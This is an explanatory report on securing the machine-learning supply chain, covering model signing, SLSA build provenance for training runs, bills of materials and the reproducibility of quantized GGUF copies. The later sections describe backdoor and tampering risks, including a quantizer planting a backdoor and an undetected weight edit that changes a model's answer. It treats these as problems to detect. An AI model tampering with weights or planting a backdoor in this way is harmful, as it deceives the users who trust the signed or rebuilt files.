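CoSAI's claim that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub is about right for users who require a signature from a named producer, but it fails for users who also accept unsigned models. A hub can make a signed model unsigned by deleting a small file, then alter the weights freely. Kliukovkin addresses this in a proposal for KServe, a system that runs models on clusters of machines. In its strict mode, a model does not start if its signature is missing, or if the verifier crashes or cannot reach the services it needs. An attacker who controls the storage could exploit this to keep a service offline, a risk Kliukovkin accepts. The proposal also has a mode that only issues warnings, for operators who are moving an existing system to signed models. He states that this mode does not guarantee integrity.

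A company that rejected every unsigned model today would lose access to much of what public hubs offer. It could instead keep a list of producers who sign everything they release, and reject any unsigned model attributed to one of them. Models from other producers would go through the company's existing review. CoSAI argues that nobody can pass off a model as producer B's if B has signed all its models, but this similarly protects only users who know that B does so.

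A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is the latest version. If the laboratory signed a model in January and a corrected version in June, a hub could keep serving the January files, whose signature remains valid. The hub could also substitute a different model that the laboratory signed with the same identity. Kliukovkin therefore wants the user's rule to state the model's name and, where possible, its version. He leaves open how a user could tell that a version is the most recent.

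Who signs also matters. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes signatures by a package's maintainer from signatures by the registry that distributes it. Registry signatures are easier for maintainers, but they cannot reveal a change the registry made before it signed. CoSAI's claim therefore holds only if the producer signs first. Sigstore has proposed that hubs could sign unsigned models at upload. This would protect users from later tampering, but they would still have to trust the hub.

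Finally, the check has to run where the model files are available. Many clusters have software that approves or rejects a program before it starts. That software can verify a container because the request includes the container's digest. But when KServe fetches a model from ordinary cloud storage or Hugging Face, the download begins after the approval, so the software can't check the files. Kliukovkin would put the check in the component that downloads them. Even then, another program with access to the same disk could change the files between the check and their use.

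All this applies to the files the producer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own computers typically use quantized copies, usually made by somebody else.

### Adoption

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. Signed models have a badge on their web pages, and users can also list them from the command line.

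NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and release, and considers a second signature at publication a useful addition. NVIDIA's published example of the badge is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who verifies the model's signature with NVIDIA's certificate can confirm that NVIDIA published those files, but has no proof from Meta that they match what Meta trained.

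Kaggle, which Google owns, is the other hub with reported support. Software that runs models has been slower to add support. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators still had to arrange their own checks when downloading a model, and the KServe proposal was under review.

Hugging Face matters more overall because it holds over two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). In the best count of signatures there, which is now old, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2 per cent were sound. They compared this with three software registries. The figure was 50.2 per cent for PyPI (Python packages) and 68.5 per cent for Maven (Java packages). Docker Hub (containers), which had dedicated signing tools, had no faulty signatures.

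The 20.2 per cent is a share of existing signatures, not of models. Unlike OMS signatures, these covered "commits", the individual changes a developer makes to a model's folder. Signed and unsigned changes could alternate in the same folder, and a valid signature on one change did not authenticate the complete model.

The study came out a year before OMS, so it cannot show how widely the new format has been adopted. The 2026 papers on this subject describe adoption without counting signatures. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August, reports that complete releases are rarely signed on open hubs.

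The older study may be more useful for its findings on incentives. Maven required signatures, and nearly all its packages had them. PyPI had reduced its emphasis on signing, and signing declined. Neither news of major attacks nor new engineering standards had a visible effect. Maintainers who signed once tended to continue. Hugging Face took no position on signing at the time.

If the pattern holds for models, Hugging Face could do more to spread signing by asking for signatures than another format or another incident would. A strict requirement might discourage the casual uploads that made the hub so large. A milder option would be to sign models automatically at upload and show a warning on those that lack a signature.

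### The cost of hashing

Checking a signature takes little time, because the manifest is small. Hashing the model takes longer, since the program has to read every byte.

Kliukovkin measured this on one cloud machine, using files of random data the size of real models. He compared a plain download with two ways of computing a SHA-256 hash. The table shows median times in seconds.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
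|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53.4 per cent for the larger file, or about 20 minutes. Most of this was spent reading the file again. The disk could read about 131 MB a second, so a second pass over 140 GB would take nearly 18 minutes even if hashing took no time. The slowdown was smaller for the smaller file because the machine could keep much of it in memory.

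The result comes from one machine with a fairly slow disk, and it supports a proposal that Kliukovkin himself wrote. He also did not measure the network requests that Sigstore verification may need. Still, the explanation is simple, and the test suggests that overhead is a weak objection to checking a model once, when it arrives.

Checking a model's signature before every use is harder, particularly on systems that load models quickly, because the processor may hash the data more slowly than storage can supply it. Some systems also copy the model directly to the GPU that runs it, bypassing the main processor.

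*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing to the GPU. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes thousands of them at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains, forming a structure known as a Merkle tree. On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds. Sentry was up to 269 times faster.

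That figure is for the SHA3 algorithm. For SHA-256, which NVIDIA and OpenSSF give as their example for OMS, the gain on the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. It reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The implementation also affects memory use. One version needed another 8.6 GB of GPU memory because it first copied GPT2-XL into a continuous block, while a version that hashed the weights in place needed 54 MB.

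Sentry checks the weights just before they are used, which closes most of the gap that Kliukovkin describes. But it can't check an existing OMS signature, because it hashes the weights in GPU memory and OMS hashes files. The publisher would have to sign Sentry's digest as well. The tokenizer isn't part of the weights, so it would need a separate check. The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, is also much smaller than Kliukovkin's 140 GB files.

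Spoczynski and Melara (2025), both Intel researchers, write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that GPU hashing cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Their estimates are not very consistent. They estimate that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to verify 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB, less than the "several minutes" they give elsewhere.

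They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte. By their own figures, the link between main memory and the GPU carries 32 GB a second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. The promise could hold only for weights already on the GPU. A time of seconds for a 100 GB model seems plausible on fast hardware, but their claim has much less support than Sentry's measurements.

Gan and Ghodsi also tested Sentry on datasets. Training programs shuffle the examples, which changes an ordinary hash, so Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the results to get the same total in any order. If the data comes from several providers, Sentry keeps a total for each one and compares it with that provider's signature. On a set of 50,000 small images, authentication took 41 per cent of the data-processing time on an ordinary processor and 13 per cent with Sentry. For a text dataset,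 the share fell from 76 to 5 per cent. The totals are complete only after the program has gone through all the data, so the model may already have trained on altered examples by the time a mismatch appears.

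## Signed records of how a model was trained

A model signature protects files only after someone signs them. The X-ray company's signature would be equally valid whether its engineers fine-tuned the approved base model on approved scans or on other data. Build provenance covers the training run itself. It is a signed statement that a certain platform ran a certain process on certain inputs and produced a file with a given digest.

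The record is only as reliable as the party that writes it. If the engineer who starts the job can also write and sign the record, users have only her word that it is accurate. SLSA therefore grades builds mainly by how hard it would be for her, or someone who has stolen her password, to falsify the record.

### The SLSA build levels

The current version of the specification is 1.2. SLSA's *Build*, the part that covers builds, defines four levels.

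| Level | Requirement | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| L1 | The platform automatically produces provenance, which may be unsigned or incomplete | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the source code | Anyone can forge or bypass the record |
| L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance itself | Changes to the file or the record after the build | A deliberate attack during the build, which may be easy |
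| L3 | The platform also stops runs from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the steps that users define | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers or people with stolen credentials | An attack through a flaw in the platform, or harmful code and data that enter as normal inputs |

An early version of SLSA had a single set of levels, 1 to 4, that also graded how source code was handled. Version 1.0 dropped the source requirements, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate track. A claim that a product meets "SLSA 4" therefore doesn't correspond to any current build level.

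The step from L2 to L3 matters most for training. A build platform runs the user's code alongside its own code, which writes and signs the record. If the two share a machine and the user's code can read the signing key, the user can sign any record. An L2 signature still has some value because forging a record takes a deliberate attack, which SLSA expects to deter employees who could lose their jobs. At L3, the user would need to find and exploit a flaw that most attackers could not exploit. Chaudhuri and colleagues want the same separation for models, so that the person who starts the training cannot control the program that writes the provenance.

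L3 does not guarantee a complete list of inputs. Neither of its two extra controls requires the platform to observe every file a job reads, so a platform could meet both and still list only the datasets the engineer named.

### Two attacks on software packages

Two attacks in 2026 show what build provenance can catch. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, on the Python package registry PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched a user's machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

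*Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and the pipeline ran a compromised one. All steps in the pipeline shared an environment that held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

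Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM as a case in which a legitimate build system produced a malicious release with valid signatures, but LiteLLM's own account contradicts this. Its initial evidence indicated that the attackers took the credentials and uploaded the packages to PyPI without using the build pipeline. LiteLLM also found no malicious code in its source repository.

If LiteLLM had normally published provenance from its pipeline, the two bad releases would have lacked it, and an installer that required it would have refused them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) similarly says that the attestations that come with its "Trusted Publishers" system let users notice a release from outside the usual workflow. LiteLLM has since adopted that system.

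But the attackers might well have been able to forge the provenance too, because a scanner that could read the publishing credentials could probably have read a signing secret in the same environment. L3 is meant to remove this weakness. LiteLLM is also working to reduce it by moving tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments and replacing stored credentials with short-lived ones.

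LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes. The longer period seems more plausible because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, far above the package's usual rate of about 1,700. Simple precautions would have protected users even without signatures. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release.

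In May 2026, another group of attackers did go through the build system. According to SLSA (2026), they exploited a misconfigured workflow at TanStack, a publisher of JavaScript packages, and extracted an identity token from a build machine's memory. They used the token to sign through Sigstore and compromised 84 package files across 42 packages. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attestations were cryptographically valid and looked exactly like genuine ones.

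Several reports described them as valid L3 attestations. SLSA disagrees, because the build platform did not meet L3's isolation requirements. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the objection is fair, since L3 explicitly requires platforms to keep signing secrets away from users' build steps. Users still cannot tell from a valid attestation whether the platform behind it was properly isolated, so they need to assess the platform separately.

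### Why retraining rarely gives the same weights

After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its previous 20 releases by comparing each package with the matching source code. A laboratory that discovered a break-in on its training platform could not audit its models this way, because weights have no readable source and a second training run rarely reproduces them.

Rounding contributes to this because it can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. During training, a GPU adds up corrections from many examples in an order that can vary between runs, so the weights from different runs gradually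 diverge.

Cesarano and Monperrus give two more reasons why repeating a training run may produce a different model. A training framework may choose among several routines for the same operation, and a new graphics driver can change how the chip does the arithmetic. They call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is a little strong, because frameworks such as PyTorch have settings that force a fixed order of operations, though these usually slow training. An auditor would still need the same chips, software versions, data order and random seeds, and, for a large model, enough money to repeat the whole run.

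SLSA lets a platform issue provenance for an existing ordinary software package by rebuilding it, but the platform usually has to record a training job while it runs.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much of the process users must take on trust. An auditor with access to the hospitals' original scans could rerun the cleaning script and compare hashes, and could check the conversion of the final checkpoint into SafeTensors the same way. Only the fine-tuning in between would depend on the platform's signed record.

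### What makes a training run hard to supervise

Large training runs differ from ordinary builds in several ways that make L3 harder to reach.

Training runs can last for weeks, and they often stop and restart from a checkpoint. Each restart reads a large file from storage that other people may be able to change. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint when a long job runs in a shared environment, so that an attacker cannot interrupt the job and make it resume from an altered checkpoint. But checkpoints can be huge and signing them takes time, so Google's signing library does not do this by default.

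Training runs need GPUs or TPUs, often on many machines that exchange data throughout. The isolation techniques that build services use are harder to apply to this hardware.

Finally, engineers may sideload data or code into a running job. To record these additions, the platform has to monitor every way inputs could enter the job. For example, an engineer with command-line access to the training machine could open a file that the platform does not record.

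Chaudhuri and colleagues propose reusable trainers that would let her choose the settings and the data but not change how the trainers record them. This would suit the X-ray company, whose fine-tuning follows a routine, but it would seriously restrict a research team that rewrites its training code every week.

A company that runs its own training platform can protect itself against a dishonest engineer in this way. Its customers still have to trust the company, which controls the platform and its signing key.

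### A provenance statement and an acceptance policy

SLSA recommends a format for build provenance but does not require it. Suppose the X-ray company fine-tunes the laboratory's base model on its own hosted platform. The platform might fill in the format's main fields as follows, with invented digests shortened to eight characters.

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The finished artifact | `xray-detector.safetensors`, 7be41c90 |
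| `builder` | The platform that ran the job and signs the record | Company training platform, production |
| `buildType` | The kind of process | Image fine-tuning, workflow version 3 |
| `externalParameters` | Settings that the engineer chose | 12 passes over the data, learning rate 0.0001, all but the last two layers frozen |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Inputs to the job | Base model, 51d0aa3e; scans from hospital A, c2f86b17; scans from hospital B, 08e93d54; training container, f6a7201b |
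| `metadata` | Details of the run | Job 4172, 3 March 2026, 09:10 to 17:45 |

Before an application developer can use the model, the company's software checks the statement against a policy.

| Rule | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The production training platform signed the record | The signature is valid and comes from that platform | Pass |
| The record describes this model file | Both digests are 7be41c90 | Pass |
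| The company has approved the workflow and container | Both are on the approved list | Pass |
| The base model is the laboratory's signed release | The digest matches the signed file | Pass |
| The company has approved every dataset | Hospital A's digest matches, but the approved digest for hospital B is 94b1e6c2 | Fail |

The software blocks the release, and someone investigates. Perhaps a radiologist corrected several labels after the data team approved the scans. If the team reviews and approves the corrected set, the model passes without retraining. If nobody can explain the difference, the company should discard the model.

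The policy would also stop a model that an engineer trained on her own workstation, because the platform would not have signed a record for it. But if she trained on the platform and brought in extra scans by a route it did not monitor, the record would omit those scans and the model could still pass every rule.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can describe only steps with a single parent. This seems to understate what the formats can do, because the statement in the example lists a base model and two datasets. Their complaint about missing decisions is more convincing, because the statement would not include the rule the company used to choose this version of the model for release.

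A company also needs to decide what to do with the many models that have no provenance. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that would allow, quarantine or block a model after checking two sets of claims. Training claims, in signed in-toto attestations, cover how the model was made, including its data, code, software environment and hardware. Release claims cover what a user needs to know to run the model safely, such as its file format, whether it contains custom code and which permissions it requires.

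In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and records what is missing. The publisher could then supply provenance or convert the file to a safer format. If the organisation has a sandbox, it could also load the model there and block the model if it tries to contact an outside server.

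The four-page paper is a proposal and reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a reproduced attack on the PyTorch framework, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face and some backdoored models. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect coverage score, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless models is just as important.

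The proposal also does not specify who must issue the training claims. If the trainer can issue them, a valid signature adds little assurance beyond the trainer's own word. Some claims would contain only hashes of details such as the training settings. An auditor can use a hash to check those details if the developer reveals them later, but a policy cannot use it to judge whether the settings were acceptable.

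### Three ways to record inputs

The policy above is only useful if the list of inputs is complete. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to compile one. All three require datasets and models to have unique identifiers and immutable versions. Google has found it difficult to add provenance to training workflows designed without it.

One option is to put logging into the libraries that load datasets and save checkpoints. When the X-ray job loads hospital A's scans, the library records the dataset's identifier and version. Google's loading libraries can use identifiers from its data catalogue, which link a job to an exact snapshot. This gives a clear record with little extra work for the engineer, but it misses anything her code reads without the library. The library also runs inside her job, where she may be able to alter it.

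Storage logs avoid that problem because the storage system records every file access, whatever code made the request. But they are harder to interpret. If a log shows that one account read 40,000 files on the day of the job, somebody still has to work out which datasets the files belonged to and which of the account's jobs read them. A job may also open a dataset only to count its examples, so a read does not prove that the model trained on the data.

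A sandbox gives the strongest record. The engineer declares the inputs and outputs in advance, and the sandbox blocks everything else and logs what the job uses. Extra scans would cause an error instead of a gap in the record. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider this the ideal, but an organisation would have to require every workflow to run inside it.

Combining the first two methods seems a sensible compromise for an organisation that cannot yet isolate its training jobs. The library can provide a readable list of files, and the storage logs can reveal any that the list omits, though an investigator would still have to explain those omitted files.

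### AIBoMGen and Atlas

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ghent University prototype of the same name that implements a strict version of the sandbox. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and some settings but cannot run scripts or open a command line on the training machine. The platform downloads the inputs into an isolated container and trains the model with a fixed workflow. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto record of the run, and produces a signed bill of materials that refers to that record. Others can check these documents and compare any file with its recorded hash.

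This is close to the reusable trainer that Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted. The developer does not write the record and cannot reach the signing key as long as the container stays secure. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. Customers would then not have to trust the developer's platform, but the developer would have to give its data to an outsider.

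AIBoMGen supports only TensorFlow classification and regression on images or tables, so it could not train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a reference design that is not ready for production.

Its reported overhead is small. In tests on one machine with a consumer graphics card, producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per job, which was 2.9 per cent of the total for a 13-second job and 0.2 per cent for one of nearly four minutes. But the longer jobs only made more passes over the same data, which does not increase the amount to hash, so the timings do not show how the overhead would grow for a dataset of many terabytes.

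The security claims have less support. The abstract states that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but the paper's threat evaluation discusses attacks and countermeasures without giving detection rates. The paper acknowledges that poisoned data in a valid format would pass. It also leaves open whether the platform keeps its central promise that users cannot run code. Keras, the TensorFlow component that loads uploaded models, can accept files with embedded code. The platform turns on a safe loading mode, but the paper calls for checking whether current versions still let such code through. If they do, a user might be able to interfere with the record from inside the container.

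Atlas, a 2025 project by the Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara with Sebastian Szyller, uses hardware to protect the record. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, it uses Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates a computation and can produce signed evidence about it. Atlas records the steps of training and later use in a log that nobody can change without detection, and gives users attestations about the model.

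Vandendriessche and colleagues accept that Atlas offers strong guarantees if the hardware is secure, but they criticise it for needing special processors, lacking a standard bill of materials and being hard to fit into existing training systems. Their own project, AIBoMGen, competes with Atlas and excludes nearly all existing training systems. Both teams accept that secure hardware may eventually be needed, and Vandendriessche and colleagues would like to add it to AIBoMGen so that developers can run more of their own code.

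### Provenance and bills of materials

AIBoMGen produces both a bill of materials, which lists what is in an artifact, and provenance, which also describes how the artifact was made. A platform has to sign provenance at the higher SLSA levels, but a bill of materials can be unsigned, and someone can write one by hand years after the training run.

Two software standards now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, has a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), and SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile with fields for models. Tan and colleagues would use CycloneDX for their release claims. These include scan results, evaluation summaries and the permissions a model needs, which don't normally belong in a record of the training run.

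In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues saw little need for a separate ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials). They thought SLSA provenance could hold the same supply-chain information, and that a model card, the short description developers publish with a model, typically contained the rest. They acknowledged that this view might change and listed the choice between an ML-BOM and provenance as an open question for the industry. Google had some interest in the answer because it had created SLSA.

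They were probably right about the supply-chain information, since a provenance statement can list a base model and datasets. Their argument about model cards is weaker, because developers write the cards by hand and a program cannot reliably extract a licence or a known limitation from free text. A bill of materials puts such details in fixed fields that software can search. It may also help developers with the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

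Another advantage is that a bill of materials can cover models that already exist. A tool called ALOHA compiles one from a model's information on Hugging Face. This could help a company that uses hundreds of models whose provenance nobody recorded. The result is only an inventory, though, because ALOHA's information comes from what the uploader wrote and not from the training itself.

Bills of materials also have drawbacks. Somebody has to update them whenever a component changes, and the two standards are not always compatible. In a survey that Vandendriessche and colleagues cite, only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software. A separate list of datasets may stop matching the one in the provenance.

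AIBoMGen avoids that last problem by generating both documents from the same run. A company could also have its training platform fill in the inputs, software and settings. Developers would still have to supply the intended uses and known limitations, and the document should label those fields as the developers' own statements.

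## Quantized and fine-tuned copies of signed models

A developer's signature covers the files the developer released, but many people run modified copies made by someone else. A large language model rarely fits on a home computer, so a volunteer quantizes it, storing most weights in four or five bits instead of 16, and uploads the smaller copy. Other people fine-tune the model on new data or merge its weights with another model's. All of these steps change the weights, so the developer's signature doesn't match the modified files.

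Much of what people download now comes from intermediaries who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrated on this kind of work. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 113,000 derivatives on the site.

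### What the quantizer's signature proves

Suppose a laboratory signs a language model and a volunteer signs a quantized copy in the same OMS format. The volunteer's signature shows who published the copy, but it would be just as valid if the volunteer had planted a backdoor while quantizing.

The volunteer could add a signed statement that the copy derives from the laboratory's model, but users would still have to trust the volunteer. A stronger check is to quantize the original again and compare hashes. Training can rarely be checked this way because a second run usually gives different weights, but quantization is a much shorter calculation. Liu and Tsai investigated how often an outsider could repeat quantization exactly.

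GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Many GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight is stored as a small whole number, called a code, that approximates the original weight when multiplied by the scale. The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. It can also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text, to give important weights more influence over the choice of scale.

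The finished file therefore depends on more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai write the process as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). Q is the quantized file, W the full-precision weights, θ the recipe that assigns a format to each part of the model, and C the calibration file. M covers the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights, and E is the environment, which includes the llama.cpp version, the compiler and the processor type.

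### The 198 repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each and asked four questions:

1. Can an outsider get the full-precision weights?
2. Does the publisher record which quantization program and version made the file?
3. Can an outsider get the calibration file, if the publisher used one?
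4. Does the publisher record anything about the build environment, such as the compiler or processor type?

No repository met all four conditions. The weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 repositories (74.7 per cent). This count is generous because public weights from any base model the repository named were enough to qualify, even though for a fine-tuned model those are the parent's weights. Only 111 repositories qualify if the repository itself must supply the full-precision file.

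The fourth condition failed in every case, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, 18 of them from two publishers who use standard templates, but none listed the compiler or processor type used for quantization.

The score of zero measures what publishers record. Many of the files can still be reproduced, as Liu and Tsai showed by rebuilding eight files from four repositories. All four belong to one publisher, who provides the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai first used only the information on the model card, then added the exact recipe and a compiler setting that affects rounding, both of which the card omits. Q4_K_M and Q8_0 are common formats that use roughly four and eight bits per weight.

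| Files | Rebuilt from the card alone | Rebuilt with both settings, x86 | Rebuilt with both settings, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A match here means all the stored weights were identical bit for bit. Liu and Tsai excluded the metadata at the start of the file from the comparison because the program writes the calibration file's local path there.

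The recipe was missing because a name such as Q4_K_M refers to a standard preset, which the publisher had not followed. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher kept some parts at full precision and gave others five, six or eight bits. The published file lists the format of each part, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from it. They tried all 23 available formats for the smallest model. None matched when they used only the name, but all 23 matched when they used the recipe. A model from IBM's Granite family showed the same pattern.

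On x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, the default build already had the right compiler setting, so the recipe was enough. A verifier who guessed that the publisher had used such a machine could have rebuilt at least three of the 198 files. Liu and Tsai didn't attempt the rest, so nobody knows how many would match under a reasonable guess.

The one failure on x86 came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose compiled code depends on the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. The two extra failures on Arm were much less serious. One tensor in each file contained all-zero blocks, which the two processor types stored with different codes but the same numerical value.

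The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the text linked in the model card, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055 per cent, yet quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a quantized copy therefore has to supply the calibration file.

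These results are probably close to a best case, because Liu and Tsai chose a publisher who discloses more than most. Outsiders could not obtain the weights or calibration data for 50 of the 198 repositories, so they could not repeat those calculations with any settings.

### How a compiler changes the weights

The compiler setting controls floating-point contraction. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, rounding only at the end. If the multiplication and addition are separate operations, the processor rounds after each. A compiler may choose either method for the same source code.

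Two computers that keep three significant digits can both follow their rules correctly and still get different answers for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. A computer that rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001.

Such a small difference can decide which of two nearly equal scales appears to have the smaller error, and the choice of scale can change the codes. With a scale of 0.105, a weight of 0.37 is about 3.52 steps from zero, so the program stores the code 4, and the file represents the weight as 0.42. With a scale of 0.106, the same weight is about 3.49 steps from zero, so the code is 3 and the file represents the weight as 0.318.

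The problem also occurs outside AI. Banks run the same pricing and risk models on different processors, and according to *Reproducible floating-point results*, changing platforms can invalidate figures that a business department has already approved.

Liu and Tsai quantized one model with the default builds of llama.cpp on an Arm-based Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. The results differed for three of the four formats. When they turned off floating-point contraction, all four matched. A developer had already reported the cause and proposed this fix to llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project hadn't adopted it by September.

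The fix had almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and found that it rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06 per cent increase is too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one model of 1.5 billion parameters, in one format and on one collection of text, but a different rounding rule seems unlikely to do much harm elsewhere.

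Liu and Tsai found that skipping the fix and accepting any copy close enough to the rebuild would leave room for an attacker. Ordinary differences between environments were small, and a statistical test could distinguish them from random tampering above a certain amount. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, up to about two million small random changes could pass as ordinary variation. A targeted attack needed far less tampering. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their tests didn't detect it. An exact comparison would have detected even one changed bit.

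### What Debian does differently

Volunteers have built this kind of check for ordinary software. Users of Debian, a free operating system, mostly install packages that Debian has already compiled, and its developers want anyone to be able to rebuild those packages bit for bit.

According to Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment*, developers can either stop the build environment from affecting the result or record it so that others can recreate it. Debian saves this record in a `.buildinfo` file, which is usually signed. Debian says the file lists the system architecture and the installed packages, including the compiler. GGUF has no place for this information.

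*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) reported in May 2026 that independent rebuilds from these records matched 97.2 per cent of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release, and 98.3 per cent of packages that work on any processor. Most failures in Debian come from timestamps and the names of build folders, which developers can often remove without changing what the program does. In a quantized model, the differences are in the weights, so cleaning up the descriptive data doesn't help.

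The two projects' numbers aren't directly comparable. Debian's percentages measure successful rebuilds, while Liu and Tsai's zero is the number of repositories with a complete record. Liu and Tsai compare their result with a figure of over 96 per cent for an older Debian release, but that figure comes from a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. Levsen's figures are a better comparison because they cover the packages Debian distributes. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team likewise argued in a follow-up message that what matters to users is whether someone can reproduce the programs they actually run.

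Debian has also begun to enforce the practice. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if they fail the reproducibility test, and it blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Debian had only recommended reproducibility since 2017, and its volunteers fixed more than 4,300 related bugs on the way to requiring it. The first step for llama.cpp is easier, because one change to its default settings would remove most of the variation that Liu and Tsai found in newer releases.

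### A signed list of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. Unlike an OMS manifest, which lists the files in a release, it would contain:

- a hash of the full-precision weights
- the recipe for every part of the model
- a hash of the exact calibration file
- the llama.cpp release, processor type and compiler settings
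- the tokenizer, chat template and other components.

Independent rebuilders would repeat the calculation and publish signed results in a public log. Users could then check the log to see whether the rebuilders got the same file, instead of repeating the calculation themselves. SLSA provenance already has general fields that could hold these inputs, but it doesn't require this much detail.

Debian users can already try a similar arrangement. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration of repro-threshold, a tool that requests signed attestations from two independent rebuilders before installing a package. It installs the package only if the package and all its dependencies are reproducible.

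Rebuilding quantized models should take modest computing resources. Liu and Tsai used one Apple computer and one workstation for models of up to 14 billion parameters. But their proposal requires publishers to release large full-precision files and somebody to run the rebuilders. Hugging Face seems the natural candidate to run them because it already stores most of the inputs, though users would also want at least one rebuilder that Hugging Face doesn't control.

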